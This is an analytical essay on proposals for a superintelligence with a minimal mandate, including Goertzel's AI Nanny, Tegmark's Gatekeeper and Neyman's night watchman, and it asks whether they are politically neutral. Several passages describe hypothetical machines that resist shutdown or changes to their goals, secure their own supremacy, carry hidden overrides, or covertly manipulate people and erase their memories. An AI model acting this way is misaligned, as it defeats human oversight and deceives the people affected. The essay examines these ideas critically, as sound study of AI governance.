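# Minimal-mandate superintelligence and the search for a neutral default

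## Why a superintelligence with very little to do looks neutral

A minimal-mandate superintelligence is a proposed artificial intelligence with enormous power and very few duties. Its instructions would let it act only to prevent a short list of disasters, such as a world war or an engineered plague, and would otherwise require it to leave people alone. Versions of the idea include Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny (2011) and Eric Neyman's night watchman (2025). The idea is attractive because such a machine would seem to keep everyone alive without telling them how to live. That would make it a neutral default, meaning a starting arrangement that favours no contested view of how people should live. It is less clear whether it really would be neutral, partly because the word has several meanings.

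### The machine and its instructions

A superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, includes economic, military and scientific capacities in its definition. Military capacity matters here because an ASI that forbids wars has to be able to stop them. Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. Proposals for a minimal mandate tend to assume that someone has solved alignment and focus on what comes next. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines a world in which researchers have learned to train AIs they can trust, but rival countries are still racing each other towards superintelligence.

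A superintelligence well ahead of every competitor could become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. Under this definition, a singleton need not meddle. In an early sketch of the minimal mandate, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for example to guarantee security.

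The case for a singleton is that it can solve problems, such as arms races, that independent powers cannot solve among themselves. But a civilisation with one top authority has no other power to rely on if that authority governs badly. Bostrom observed that when one state stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies may inspire reform. These correctives would be missing under a bad singleton, which might also be permanent. Writers on AI call that permanence lock-in, a state in which no one can any longer change the prevailing values, institutions or holders of power.

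A minimal mandate is meant to provide coordination without lock-in. It combines a list of things to prevent, a rule of non-interference everywhere else, and a way to end the arrangement. In Neyman's version, the list includes invasions, large-scale bioterror and the construction of competing ASIs, while nation-states still handle one-off murders and other small crimes. A consensus of the major powers could amend the ASI's duties or retire it. Neyman expects the ASI to lock in almost nothing, largely because its role is so limited.

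### The blueprint objection

Suspicion of grand plans is much older than AI. A classic statement of it is *Utopia and Violence* (1948), in which the philosopher Karl Popper argued against the view that rational politics must first settle on an ideal society and then work towards it from a blueprint. The blueprint objection is that planning an ideal society imposes the planners' fallible values on everyone else.

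Popper argued that science cannot determine which picture of the ideal state to pursue, just as an engineer can learn from physics how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not which of them to build. Disagreements about the ideal state therefore resemble religious ones, and a planner who means to succeed must win over rivals or crush them. Reaching the ideal also takes a long time, and people's ideas change along the way. If the planner changes the goal to match, the steps already taken may lead away from it, but keeping the goal fixed requires suppressing criticism and even the memory of competing ideals. Popper concluded that utopian engineers must become "omniscient as well as omnipotent", which he meant as ridicule but which comes close to describing a superintelligence.

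A superintelligence might escape part of Popper's objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also held that society is too complex for anyone to foresee what a large reform will do, and that authoritarian planners silence the critics who could have told them its effects. A superintelligence might foresee much more than a planning ministry. But the objection about ends would remain, since on Popper's account no amount of knowledge settles which end to pursue.

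The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar complaint about economic planning in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that only the experts know which people's needs conflict, so they inevitably "impose their scale of preferences" on the community. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, went further in *On the Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) and called the perfect society "conceptually incoherent", because some great goods, such as total liberty and equality, cannot coexist.

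Popper's advice explains much of the minimal mandate's appeal. He wanted politics to eliminate concrete evils and leave happiness to private effort, because people agree far more easily on what is intolerable than on what is ideal. He even saw no reason why an international police force could not suppress aggression between states, and a superintelligence that stops wars and plagues resembles a more capable version of that force. But Popper's evils included poverty, unemployment and illiteracy, which go beyond a night watchman's duties. He also wanted reformers to persuade people patiently. In his "piecemeal" method, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they change one institution at a time and correct it as the results come in. Installing a superintelligence that no one can resist would be nearly the opposite of that method.

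Another answer to the blueprint objection is to give the machine a procedure for finding out what people want instead of a finished plan. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words without getting him the diamond. An AI built on CEV would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. The designers don't have to describe a good society. They supply only a starting process, which can replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes are for something else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares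 this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree on the experimental method. It also discusses the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and who would have needed an instruction that could outgrow their own ideals. But Arbital advises that CEV is much too hard for anyone's first attempt, and that the first advanced AI should carry out some limited task. A minimal mandate would suit the period before CEV can be attempted. It leaves living people to decide later what a good society is, whereas CEV would have a machine compute the answer.

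### Two arguments

The argument that a minimal mandate is neutral is short.

1. No one should impose a contested picture of the good life on everyone.
2. A superintelligence that blocks disasters and then withdraws imposes no such picture.
3. So a minimal mandate is the acceptable default for a first superintelligence.

The blueprint objection supports the first premise, and the prospect of lock-in raises the stakes, since human tyrants eventually die. For the second premise, a defender can borrow Hayek's contrast between the Highway Code and orders telling people where to go. All drivers obey the same code but choose their own destinations. Neyman similarly argues that the night watchman would keep the peace without deciding how to allocate the universe.

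The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because a mandate could avoid this one fault and have others, and some rival arrangement might avoid it too. But the second premise is what attracts most people who like the idea, and it is the one critics attack.

Their argument has one more step.

1. An agent with decisive power shapes the outcome whether it acts or refrains.
2. Choosing what such an agent will prevent means ranking some outcomes below others.
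3. A ranking of outcomes is a value commitment.
4. So a minimal mandate imposes a value commitment on everyone who lives under it.

Hayek unexpectedly supplies some of the best support for the claim about acting and refraining. He argued that general rules can be impartial because the legislator cannot know in advance which particular people they will help. Where a state can foresee exactly what each course of action will do to particular people, he held, it is choosing between their ends. A superintelligence would foresee a great deal. If it can tell that a trade dispute, left alone, will ruin one country and enrich its neighbour, its restraint looks much less like following an impartial rule and more like choosing between the two countries.

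A defender can reply that the rule-makers are the humans who draft the mandate, that they don't know most of its effects, and that a machine following their fixed rules makes no new choice between countries. This reply is fair, but only for effects the drafters cannot foresee, and some effects are obvious from the start. For example, everyone negotiating the mandate will know who loses from a ban on rival machines.

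The steps about ranking are harder to reject. Popper admitted that some people "love and venerate violence" and would find a life without it shallow. He hated violence, but he regarded this as a disagreement about ends, which science could not settle. A superintelligence that keeps the peace takes a side in that disagreement. The exit also requires a ranking, because somebody has to decide that humans should get control back, and on what terms. Yudkowsky conceded the same kind of point about his own proposal: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

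However, the critics' conclusion does not directly contradict the defenders' second premise, because a value commitment need not be a contested picture of the good life. Preferring human survival to extinction means ranking outcomes, but monks and gamblers can share that preference without changing how they live. The critics refute the claim of neutrality only if the mandate's values turn out to be seriously contested or extend beyond survival to how people live.

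In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2012) develops a position of this modest kind for ordinary states. He distinguishes neutrality as a master principle, which constrains every other value, from neutrality as a "downstream" value, which rests on commitments that aren't meant to be neutral. For example, a constitution might protect all speech equally because its drafters believe that open debate reveals the truth. This even-handed protection rests on a substantive belief. Someone defending a minimal mandate could likewise admit that it rests on the value of survival and maintain that, given that starting point, it treats people evenly. However, not everyone could claim even treatment. Patten's version rests on giving people a fair opportunity to pursue the lives they have chosen, so it doesn't require accommodating people whose outlook would deny others that opportunity.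 A mandate that rests on survival would presumably not require accommodating people willing to gamble with everyone's survival.

### Neutral in aim, in justification or in effect

But in what respect is such a superintelligence even-handed? Suppose two people live under one item on Neyman's list, the ban on building a rival superintelligence. Ada thinks that creating a mind greater than her own is the finest thing anyone could do, and she wants to build one. Tomas wants to keep bees and bring up his children. Each has a view of what makes a life worth living, which philosophers call a conception of the good.

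On Patten's definition, a state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. The ban is neutral in this sense if its drafters want only to protect the night watchman's ability to keep the peace. Ada's disappointment is then a side effect, which the drafters may regret.

The state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. Two bans with identical wording can therefore differ in whether they are neutral. A ban probably passes if the reason for it is that a rival machine could kill everyone, including Ada and Tomas, but it fails if the reason is that a quiet human life is better than one spent making successors to humanity. Ada may object even to the first ban. If she thinks a new kind of mind would be worth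 a serious risk to the human species, then by putting safety first the state rejects her view on the question she cares about most.

The ban fails the standard of neutrality of effect. On Patten's definition, a policy violates this standard if it makes one conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference for its rivals. Ada loses her life's project, while Tomas gives up nothing and may feel safer. Neyman would have the night watchman keep improving itself so that it can safely permit stronger AIs over time, which would let Ada build more, but never a machine that could challenge it. How much she loses also depends on which baseline is appropriate. She has lost a great deal compared with a world in which she builds freely, but nothing compared with one in which somebody else's machine kills her first.

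Patten finds fault with all three standards. Aim and justification are too permissive, since a state could establish an official church purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true, and still count as neutral. Almost no policy is neutral in effect, because even the basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive. His alternative, neutrality of treatment, requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever the results. A council that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few cricketers live nearby to play a match. A government that taxes one group's goods at 25% and another's at 15% does not treat them alike. The ban on rival superintelligences resembles the tax because it singles out an activity that only Ada values, even though she and Tomas formally face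 the same rule. Patten thinks the state has a reason to avoid such departures from neutrality, but that a weightier reason can override it. Preventing extinction is about as weighty as a reason can be, so on this view the ban may well be right even though it is not neutral.

Defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Setting it aside is acceptable enough in an ordinary country, where Ada could campaign for repeal or emigrate. Under a singleton, she has no other country to move to, and campaigning helps only if it persuades whoever controls the exit. A minimal mandate can plausibly be neutral in aim, and perhaps in justification, while most of Ada's complaint still stands.

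The following sections test the second premise of the argument for neutrality, that a superintelligence which blocks disasters and then withdraws imposes no contested view of the good life. They examine each point where a value judgement could enter: the goal given to the machine, the baseline, the definition of catastrophe, the idea of freedom, and the handover to humans.

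## The proposals: nanny, gatekeeper and night watchman

People who want a superintelligence with few duties disagree about which duties it should have. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants it to help abolish disease and scarcity. The physicist Max Tegmark describes one that would let humanity die out, as long as nobody built a second superintelligence first. Neyman's night watchman falls between the two. These differences affect neutrality because some people may reject any duty that is added, but leaving one out can allow a disaster that the machine could have stopped.

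### Protection and care together

The best-known and most ambitious proposal comes from Goertzel (2011). *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* addresses the Singularity, the futurists' name for a runaway burst of technological change once machines become far more intelligent than people. Goertzel thought it was probably near, and that nobody could say whether it would bring bliss or destruction. In the meantime, he expected smaller and smaller groups to become able to do more and more harm. He asked readers to consider what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do if they teamed up with terrorists, both in 2011 and a couple of decades later.

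The other remedies available in 2011 did not convince Goertzel. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted humanity to give up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel thought government agencies were too slow and unsophisticated to enforce such a selective ban. A country that abandoned whole fields of research would give its rivals an opportunity. Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that would remain friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent, but Goertzel objected that nobody had any idea how to do this. So he proposed a less ambitious machine that would look after humanity while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. He called it a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

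The AI Nanny is "less ambitious" only in a relative sense. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, by which Goertzel meant perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in physical space. It would also control a huge force of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them. A later paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, objects that such a nanny would still be a superintelligence and hard to control. It proposes a human mind copied into a computer as the simplest and safest AI that could do the same job.

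Goertzel gave his nanny seven preprogrammed goals:

- It has a strong inhibition against changing these goals.
- It has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and any practical scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
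- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose, had they known beforehand.
- It must stay open to suggestions from intelligent, thoughtful people that it may have misinterpreted its goals.

The nanny is the most famous example of a minimal mandate, but its mandate isn't minimal. Nothing on this list explicitly requires the nanny to stop wars or plagues. It would stop them mainly because they kill people against their will. But a duty to abolish involuntary death goes much further than preventing catastrophes. It also covers car crashes, heart attacks and old age, and a machine that controls the world's robots could do something about all of them. The duty to end scarcity would make the nanny partly responsible for everyone's food and housing.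 These aims are popular, but some people think that a natural lifespan gives human life its shape, or that people ought to earn what they own. Because the nanny would abolish only involuntary death, someone who wanted a natural lifespan could still have one, but they couldn't live in a society where most other people did too.

The rule about majorities is a weaker democratic safeguard than a vote. Goertzel did not say how large a strong majority is. If it means two-thirds, the nanny could go ahead with a plan that 60% of humanity would oppose. The nanny would also predict people's reactions to its plans rather than hold a vote, and those people would have grown up in its care.

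Humans would have even less say over the goals. They could tell the nanny that it had misunderstood its instructions, but not that the instructions were wrong. Goertzel asked what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw in the approach shortly after the nanny started work, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and answered only "Oops."

The nanny's duty to give way eventually to a more intelligent AI is also in some tension with its duty to prevent threatening technologies, because an AI capable of replacing it is about as threatening as a technology could be. The nanny would therefore have to decide which research on its successor to permit. Goertzel wanted people to use the 200 years to find out what kind of Singularity they would like, but the nanny could veto their experiments.

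His argument for building the nanny has five premises.

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off the worst dangers.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
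5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel called only the fifth premise normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to happen. He regarded the other four as factual claims that were likely but not certain. But those claims and a dislike of long restrictions are not enough to make the nanny a good idea. One also has to believe that avoiding the damage is worth living under worldwide surveillance, and that 200 years is not itself a very long restriction. People who accept all four factual claims could still disagree about these value judgements.

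The facts are also disputed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. Its researchers agree with Goertzel that people can't put off superintelligence forever, but they think people can slow its arrival, and they would leave that task to humans. On the claim that a nanny is comparatively easy to create, LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that a safe one would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully friendly AI.

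Some people who discussed the idea with Goertzel before he wrote the essay objected that setting up a nanny would require a world government. He agreed that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the machine without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He found both routes conceivable, and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw how dangerous the new technologies were. Both routes could produce the same machine with the same seven goals, but countries that hadn't agreed to it would have a grievance.

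Others asked how anyone could trust the builders, who might add a secret override that made the nanny obey only them. Goertzel answered that rivals who suspected an override would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, so the builders had good reason not to add one. This is a poor deterrent, because rivals who can't inspect the machine may suspect an override whether or not it exists, and builders who left it out could still be tortured. He also suggested an open, international and democratic development process, which is more promising because it would give outsiders a chance to check for an override.

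Goertzel agreed with critics who called the idea odious. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses and admitted that the plan irritated him. But he found government odious too, and still preferred it to rule by gangs of armed thugs. He challenged his critics to offer a less odious alternative that was at least moderately realistic. His comparison with government is only partly fair. Both may be necessary evils, but citizens can sometimes remove a bad government, and Goertzel designed his nanny so that nobody could remove it early.

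Goertzel chose 200 years as the limit on the nanny's term for convenience. The phrase "within 200 years" seems to allow the term to end earlier. But when a critic asked what would happen if researchers learned after only 20 years how to build a superintelligence that stayed friendly, Goertzel accepted that everyone would have to wait another 180 years, and he recommended patience. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, he suggested launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries.

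A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) considered a permanent AI Nanny. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity arrives in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is a "motivational defeater", meaning that humanity or human-level AIs have abandoned the effort to create one. Goertzel argued that an AI Nanny was a plausible way for this to happen. People might build it to delay the Singularity until they understood it better, or to forestall it "eternally". The eternal version contradicts the one premise that he had called normative in 2011. It also means that "AI Nanny" can refer to a temporary guardian or to a permanent ruler with much the same powers.

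### Protection without care

A narrower mandate would drop the food and medicine and keep only the protection. Bostrom described an early example, an unobtrusive singleton that enforces background conditions such as security and performs "some other minimal governmental tasks". He offered it as a possibility, not a plan, and set no date for it to leave. He argued that some singletons might be huge bureaucracies that micromanage their subjects and keep expanding their powers, but others might not, and a superintelligent one might even encourage variety among its inhabitants if variety served its goals.

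But a mandate is not necessarily small just because people would barely notice it. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and extreme inequality. He also thought it could stop humanity from evolving into something dreadful by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function for the population", that is, changing which traits help people survive and reproduce. A machine might do this so gradually that nobody noticed any difference from one year to the next, yet over enough generations it would determine what sort of beings exist. Bostrom did not assign this task to his unobtrusive enforcer, and hardly anyone would call it minimal.

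*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes the narrowest mandate as one of many possible futures, without recommending it. Its Gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only job is to stop anyone from building a second one, while interfering "as little as necessary". Tegmark introduces it to fix a problem in another scenario, a society without private property in which everyone receives a guaranteed income and robots do nearly all the work. Humans are in charge there, but sooner or later one of them might build a superintelligence and end human control. The Gatekeeper would prevent this. It would keep its one goal while improving itself, and could stay in place more or less indefinitely.

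The Gatekeeper's methods would escalate. If Ada wanted to build a mind greater than her own, it might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination and discourage people from wanting a superintelligence. If she carried on, it would try to dissuade her, then distract her, and finally sabotage her project. Tegmark suggests that it might use nanotechnology to erase all record of her progress from her computers and her brain, so that she would never find out. This is a gentle intervention by the Gatekeeper's standards because it disrupts almost nothing, but many people would rather be stopped openly by force than have their memories secretly edited. The instruction to interfere "as little as necessary" has no definite meaning until somebody decides what counts as interference, and a machine that counts only visible disruption will choose manipulation over open force.

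The Gatekeeper would also be indifferent to everything else people do. Tegmark notes that it would not try to stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct. Suppose terrorists released an engineered virus that was certain to kill everyone. The Gatekeeper could easily cure it but would do nothing, because extinct humans could not build a superintelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach neutrality by making the mandate as small as possible, because a mandate with only one item doesn't secure human survival, the value people are most likely to share.

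Even this tiny mandate has large effects on technology. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's book for the Future of Life Institute, describes a world with plenty of cyborgs and slightly subhuman helper robots, in which technological progress is "forever stymied". Tegmark's book attributes this complaint to the Gatekeeper's critics. They might add that the Gatekeeper could trap humanity in the solar system if life can spread through the cosmos only with the help of a superintelligence. People could still invent anything within reach of their own minds and lesser machines. Nobody knows how much that leaves out, but a superintelligence would presumably find a good deal that they never would.

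Tegmark expects some religious people to support the Gatekeeper because they think it wrong to build a machine with godlike powers. They would welcome the limit on technology for its own sake, but it would end Ada's life's work. The Gatekeeper's only rule would give one side what it wants for ever, even if the Gatekeeper did not intend to favour either.

In Tegmark's next scenario, the protector god, the superintelligence looks after people again. It maximises human happiness through small, hidden interventions while letting people feel in control of their own lives. For instance, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. He says that, apart from the hiding, it resembles Goertzel's nanny. The comparison is loose, since Goertzel never told his nanny to maximise happiness. But Tegmark is right that someone who has accepted a superintelligence to keep humans in charge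 will be tempted to ask it for more, because letting a preventable war happen begins to look perverse once the superintelligence is watching everything anyway.

### A minimum for every citizen

The night watchman is meant to fall between these extremes. It is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. After writing his proposal, Neyman learned that the researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022 under essentially the same name. One reader of his post thought it resembled the "Security Services" in an earlier technical report by Drexler.

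Dalrymple's version is the more precise of the two that survive in any detail, and *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects his remarks on it. (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of something that works.) He wanted a singleton that would do no more and no less than ensure a baseline of security for its citizens, who might include AIs as well as humans. Everyone could have their own AI only once this watchman was in place to make sure that nobody used one to start a war. Dalrymple acknowledged that if the watchman ever failed, there would be no recovering.

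He also said what the machine should maximise. It depends on the idea of a boundary, which separates a person or other agent from the world outside and which an attacker violates. Each citizen *i* has two scores. The boundary score, b<sub>i</sub>, is zero if nobody is violating that citizen's boundaries, and it falls below zero as violations get worse. The resource score, r<sub>i</sub>, is zero if the citizen has a baseline level of access to natural resources, and negative if they fall short. On the most natural reading of Dalrymple's description, the watchman's utility is the lowest score that any citizen has:

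U = min<sub>i</sub> min(b<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose someone is attacking Tomas the beekeeper, which gives him a boundary score of −4, and Ada has no access to clean water, which gives her a resource score of −1. Everyone else's scores are zero. The watchman's utility is then −4. Stopping the attack raises it to −1, and then getting Ada her water raises it to 0. Making Ada rich or curing Tomas's boredom would not raise it any further. This ceiling is an elegant way to limit a powerful machine, because the machine has no reason to act once everyone has the minimum.

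The formula still reflects a moral position. As long as a single citizen has a score of −4, the watchman gains nothing by helping a million others with scores of −3. A utilitarian would find that absurd, because utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, but someone who thinks the worst-off should always come first might approve. The formula also doesn't specify who counts as a citizen, and the watchman's duties will depend on whether AIs do. Dalrymple's watchman also guarantees access to natural resources, so its job goes beyond prevention.

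However, it would not provide medicine. According to an explanation of Dalrymple's wider safety plan, a system that respects boundaries could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. A tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary, so nobody has crossed that boundary, and a machine that removed the tumour uninvited would itself be crossing it. The job of Goertzel's nanny would include treating the tumour.

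### Keeping the peace between great powers

Neyman's watchman deals mainly with countries. He imagines a race towards ASI in which conflict between powers such as the United States and China is escalating, and people expect to go from making most important decisions themselves to living with ASI within a year or two. The AIs in this scenario are trustworthy, so the danger comes from other humans. If many groups have powerful AIs, a few of those groups could commit mass bioterrorism. If only one or two governments have powerful AIs, a government that is falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let its enemy gain a decisive advantage. Neyman imagines the night watchman as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that ends the race.

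He claims that some version of the idea could win enough support that no powerful actor would want to block it. He also claims that it would protect humanity in the short run and lock in almost nothing, so people could settle the largest questions later, when they are wiser and more secure.

The night watchman's central duty is to keep the peace, which means preventing invasions, genocides and catastrophes such as the release of an engineered virus. Neyman expects it to do this mostly by talking. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell the Russians that it was far more powerful than they were and that the attack would fail. If they attacked anyway, it would destroy their weapons without injuring anyone.

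The night watchman must also watch for threats to the peace, and Neyman wants this surveillance to be as unintrusive as possible. A moving army is easy to spot, and a bioterrorist is harder, though he guesses not very much harder. One reader suggested that an AI inspector could search widely for self-replicating weapons, report only those, and then lose its memory of everything else, which no human inspector can do. Another reader replied that people would have little reason to believe that the searches were only for weapons, and that once the practice existed, somebody would be tempted to use it for other things. The memory wipe is an advantage over human inspectors only for people who can verify that it happens.

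The watchman must also prevent competing ASIs, which Neyman considers the biggest threat to its work. It could stop the training runs that might produce them, or audit a new ASI closely enough to be sure it would never do anything the watchman forbids. Unlike the Gatekeeper, it keeps raising the limit for everybody else as it improves itself. Neyman suggests it might pay for those improvements by participating ethically in the world economy. This is a significant concession, because a watchman that outthinks every other trader could become very wealthy, and its wealth would influence people's lives in ways its listed duties don't cover.

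It would also resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure its founders had agreed in advance. Keeping the peace arguably requires all of this, but the remaining duties Neyman proposes are harder to derive from peace alone.

One of the night watchman's duties is to block premature claims to space. Neyman asks the reader to imagine that in 1700 England had given the other major powers all its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He argues that nobody today should honour such a treaty, because those powers did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. In the same way, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop them. A reader thought this duty unnecessary, since later powers would have ignored England's claim,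 just as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up the lands outside Europe. But other countries could ignore that treaty because they had ships and guns. Under a watchman that forbids invasion, an early claim might be much harder to overturn, so Neyman has some reason to worry.

Another duty is to prevent lock-in more generally, and his example is a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself permanently. To do this, the watchman would have to judge how a country governs its own people. If a government won every election with the help of superb AI advisers, its supporters might see it as stable and popular while its opponents saw it as entrenched, and the watchman would have to decide who was right.

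The night watchman's last duty is to prevent underhanded negotiation. Neyman's example is a United States government that tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or else it will draw pictures of Muhammad. Drawing is normally legal and harms no one physically, but the threat is plainly extortion. It is less clear whether a country is extorting its neighbour when it threatens to raise its tariffs, which it has every right to do, unless the neighbour lowers its own. As one reader objected, most negotiating tactics use leverage to change what the other side does. The watchman would need a standard of fairness to tell extortion from hard bargaining, and states often disagree about what is fair.

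### Agreeing on the watchman, and dismissing it

Neyman hopes that the major powers can negotiate a document setting out what the machine must do, similar to the specifications AI companies use to describe how their models should behave. The builders would then work openly enough for every party to confirm that the machine had learned those instructions and contained no backdoor. This is a much better answer to the problem of trust than Goertzel's torturers. Neyman is unsure whether full transparency is realistic, but thinks it isn't crazy to hope for something about half as good.

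He admits that the negotiators may have to compromise, for example by making an explicit exception for Taiwan to get China's agreement. He would find this sad but possibly necessary. He compares the process with the drafting of the United States Constitution, when the states disagreed about the slave trade and how to divide seats in Congress but still reached a bargain because they all wanted a union.

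The comparison also shows a problem with such deals. The bargain stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and the people being bought and sold had no part in making it. An exception for Taiwan would have the same problem. Every government at the table might prefer the deal to an all-out race, yet it could be a disaster for the Taiwanese. Agreement among the powerful makes a mandate stable without making it neutral towards people who had no part in the negotiations.

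Another reader asked why the powers would need an ASI. Countries can already promise to punish whoever breaks an agreement, and they could have found impartial human judges long ago, but powerful states have rarely deferred to one. All an ASI clearly adds is an enforcer with no interests of its own, which would not use its surveillance for other purposes. If governments have mainly lacked the will to submit to a judge, a better judge may not change their minds. Neyman would presumably reply that the will appears when the alternative is a race that might end in nuclear war.

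However carefully the founders write the document, they will not foresee every case. Neyman first suggests leaving unforeseen cases to a body like a court, in which humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistance decide what the instructions mean. He also suggests that the watchman could resolve ambiguities itself. It might simulate a particular panel of people and do whatever they would agree on, or it might work out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". These methods could give very different results, so the choice of how to interpret the rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. For example, a panel might side with a small island state against a large neighbour, whereas a bargain weighted by power would tend to favour the neighbour.

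Neyman thinks the consensus needed to amend the watchman's duties or retire it should be hard to reach. But he doesn't want the procedure to name the United States or China, since they may no longer be important in a hundred years. Naming them might be like having an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power. He has no worked-out rule for deciding which countries count as major powers at any given time. He says countries could later decide to form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and the watchman would let them as long as nobody forced anyone to join.

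Neyman also sketches arrangements with more than one watchman. Separate systems could handle biological threats, unsafe AI and negotiations to prevent war. Or one system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision stayed within the mandate, and a third could carry it out, like the branches of a government. If the United States and China could not trust a single machine, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee America and its allies while the American one oversaw everyone else. But if China then invaded Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one. Neyman leaves open who would settle that dispute.

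A reader suggested another variant, in which each watchman has its own territory and people can move freely between them. Ada could then look for a watchman with a looser policy on building new minds, which she can't do under a single authority. But everyone else would be less safe, because a superintelligence built in the most permissive territory may not stay there.

Neyman adds that the watchman could rely on diplomacy if governments would not give it enough resources to stop an army. If governments did not fully trust AIs to be aligned, they could fall back on a conventional treaty, which would not need an AI in charge, and build stronger AIs gradually while verifying each other's training.

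### From the thinnest mandate to the thickest

Ranking the mandates by thickness takes some judgement, because a machine can be strict about a few things or mildly involved in many. Neyman's mandate forbids more kinds of conduct than Dalrymple's, but it leaves ordinary murders to the police. Dalrymple's covers every citizen's safety and also guarantees them resources, so it ranks as slightly thicker.

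| Mandate | What it prevents | What it provides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's Gatekeeper | A second superintelligence | Nothing | It may never end |
| Bostrom's subtle enforcer | Threats to security and to its own supremacy | Perhaps a few minimal governmental services | No exit specified; it could be permanently stable |
| Neyman's night watchman | Invasions, genocide, mass bioterror, rival ASIs, tampering with the watchman, premature claims to space, lock-in and underhanded bargaining | No material goods | A consensus of the major powers can retire it |
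| Dalrymple's night watchman | War and other violations of any citizen's boundaries | Baseline access to natural resources | No exit specified |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its goals, and anything that kills people against their will | Help in ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity | It hands over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years; the 2012 article also considers a permanent version |

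## Narrow goals: whether a small mandate can be given without a full set of values

Tegmark's Gatekeeper has one duty, and Goertzel's plan has only seven goals. A complete account of what people care about would be far longer, and may be impossible to write. A short mandate could therefore be a way to get a useful superintelligence without first settling what is good, but only if a machine can carry out a few duties while caring about little else. Some early critics of Goertzel's plan doubted that this was possible.

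### Is a nanny a friendly AI in disguise?

In their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, suspected that Goertzel's nanny might be "FAI-complete". This means that building it would require solving the problem of friendly AI (FAI), a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interests.

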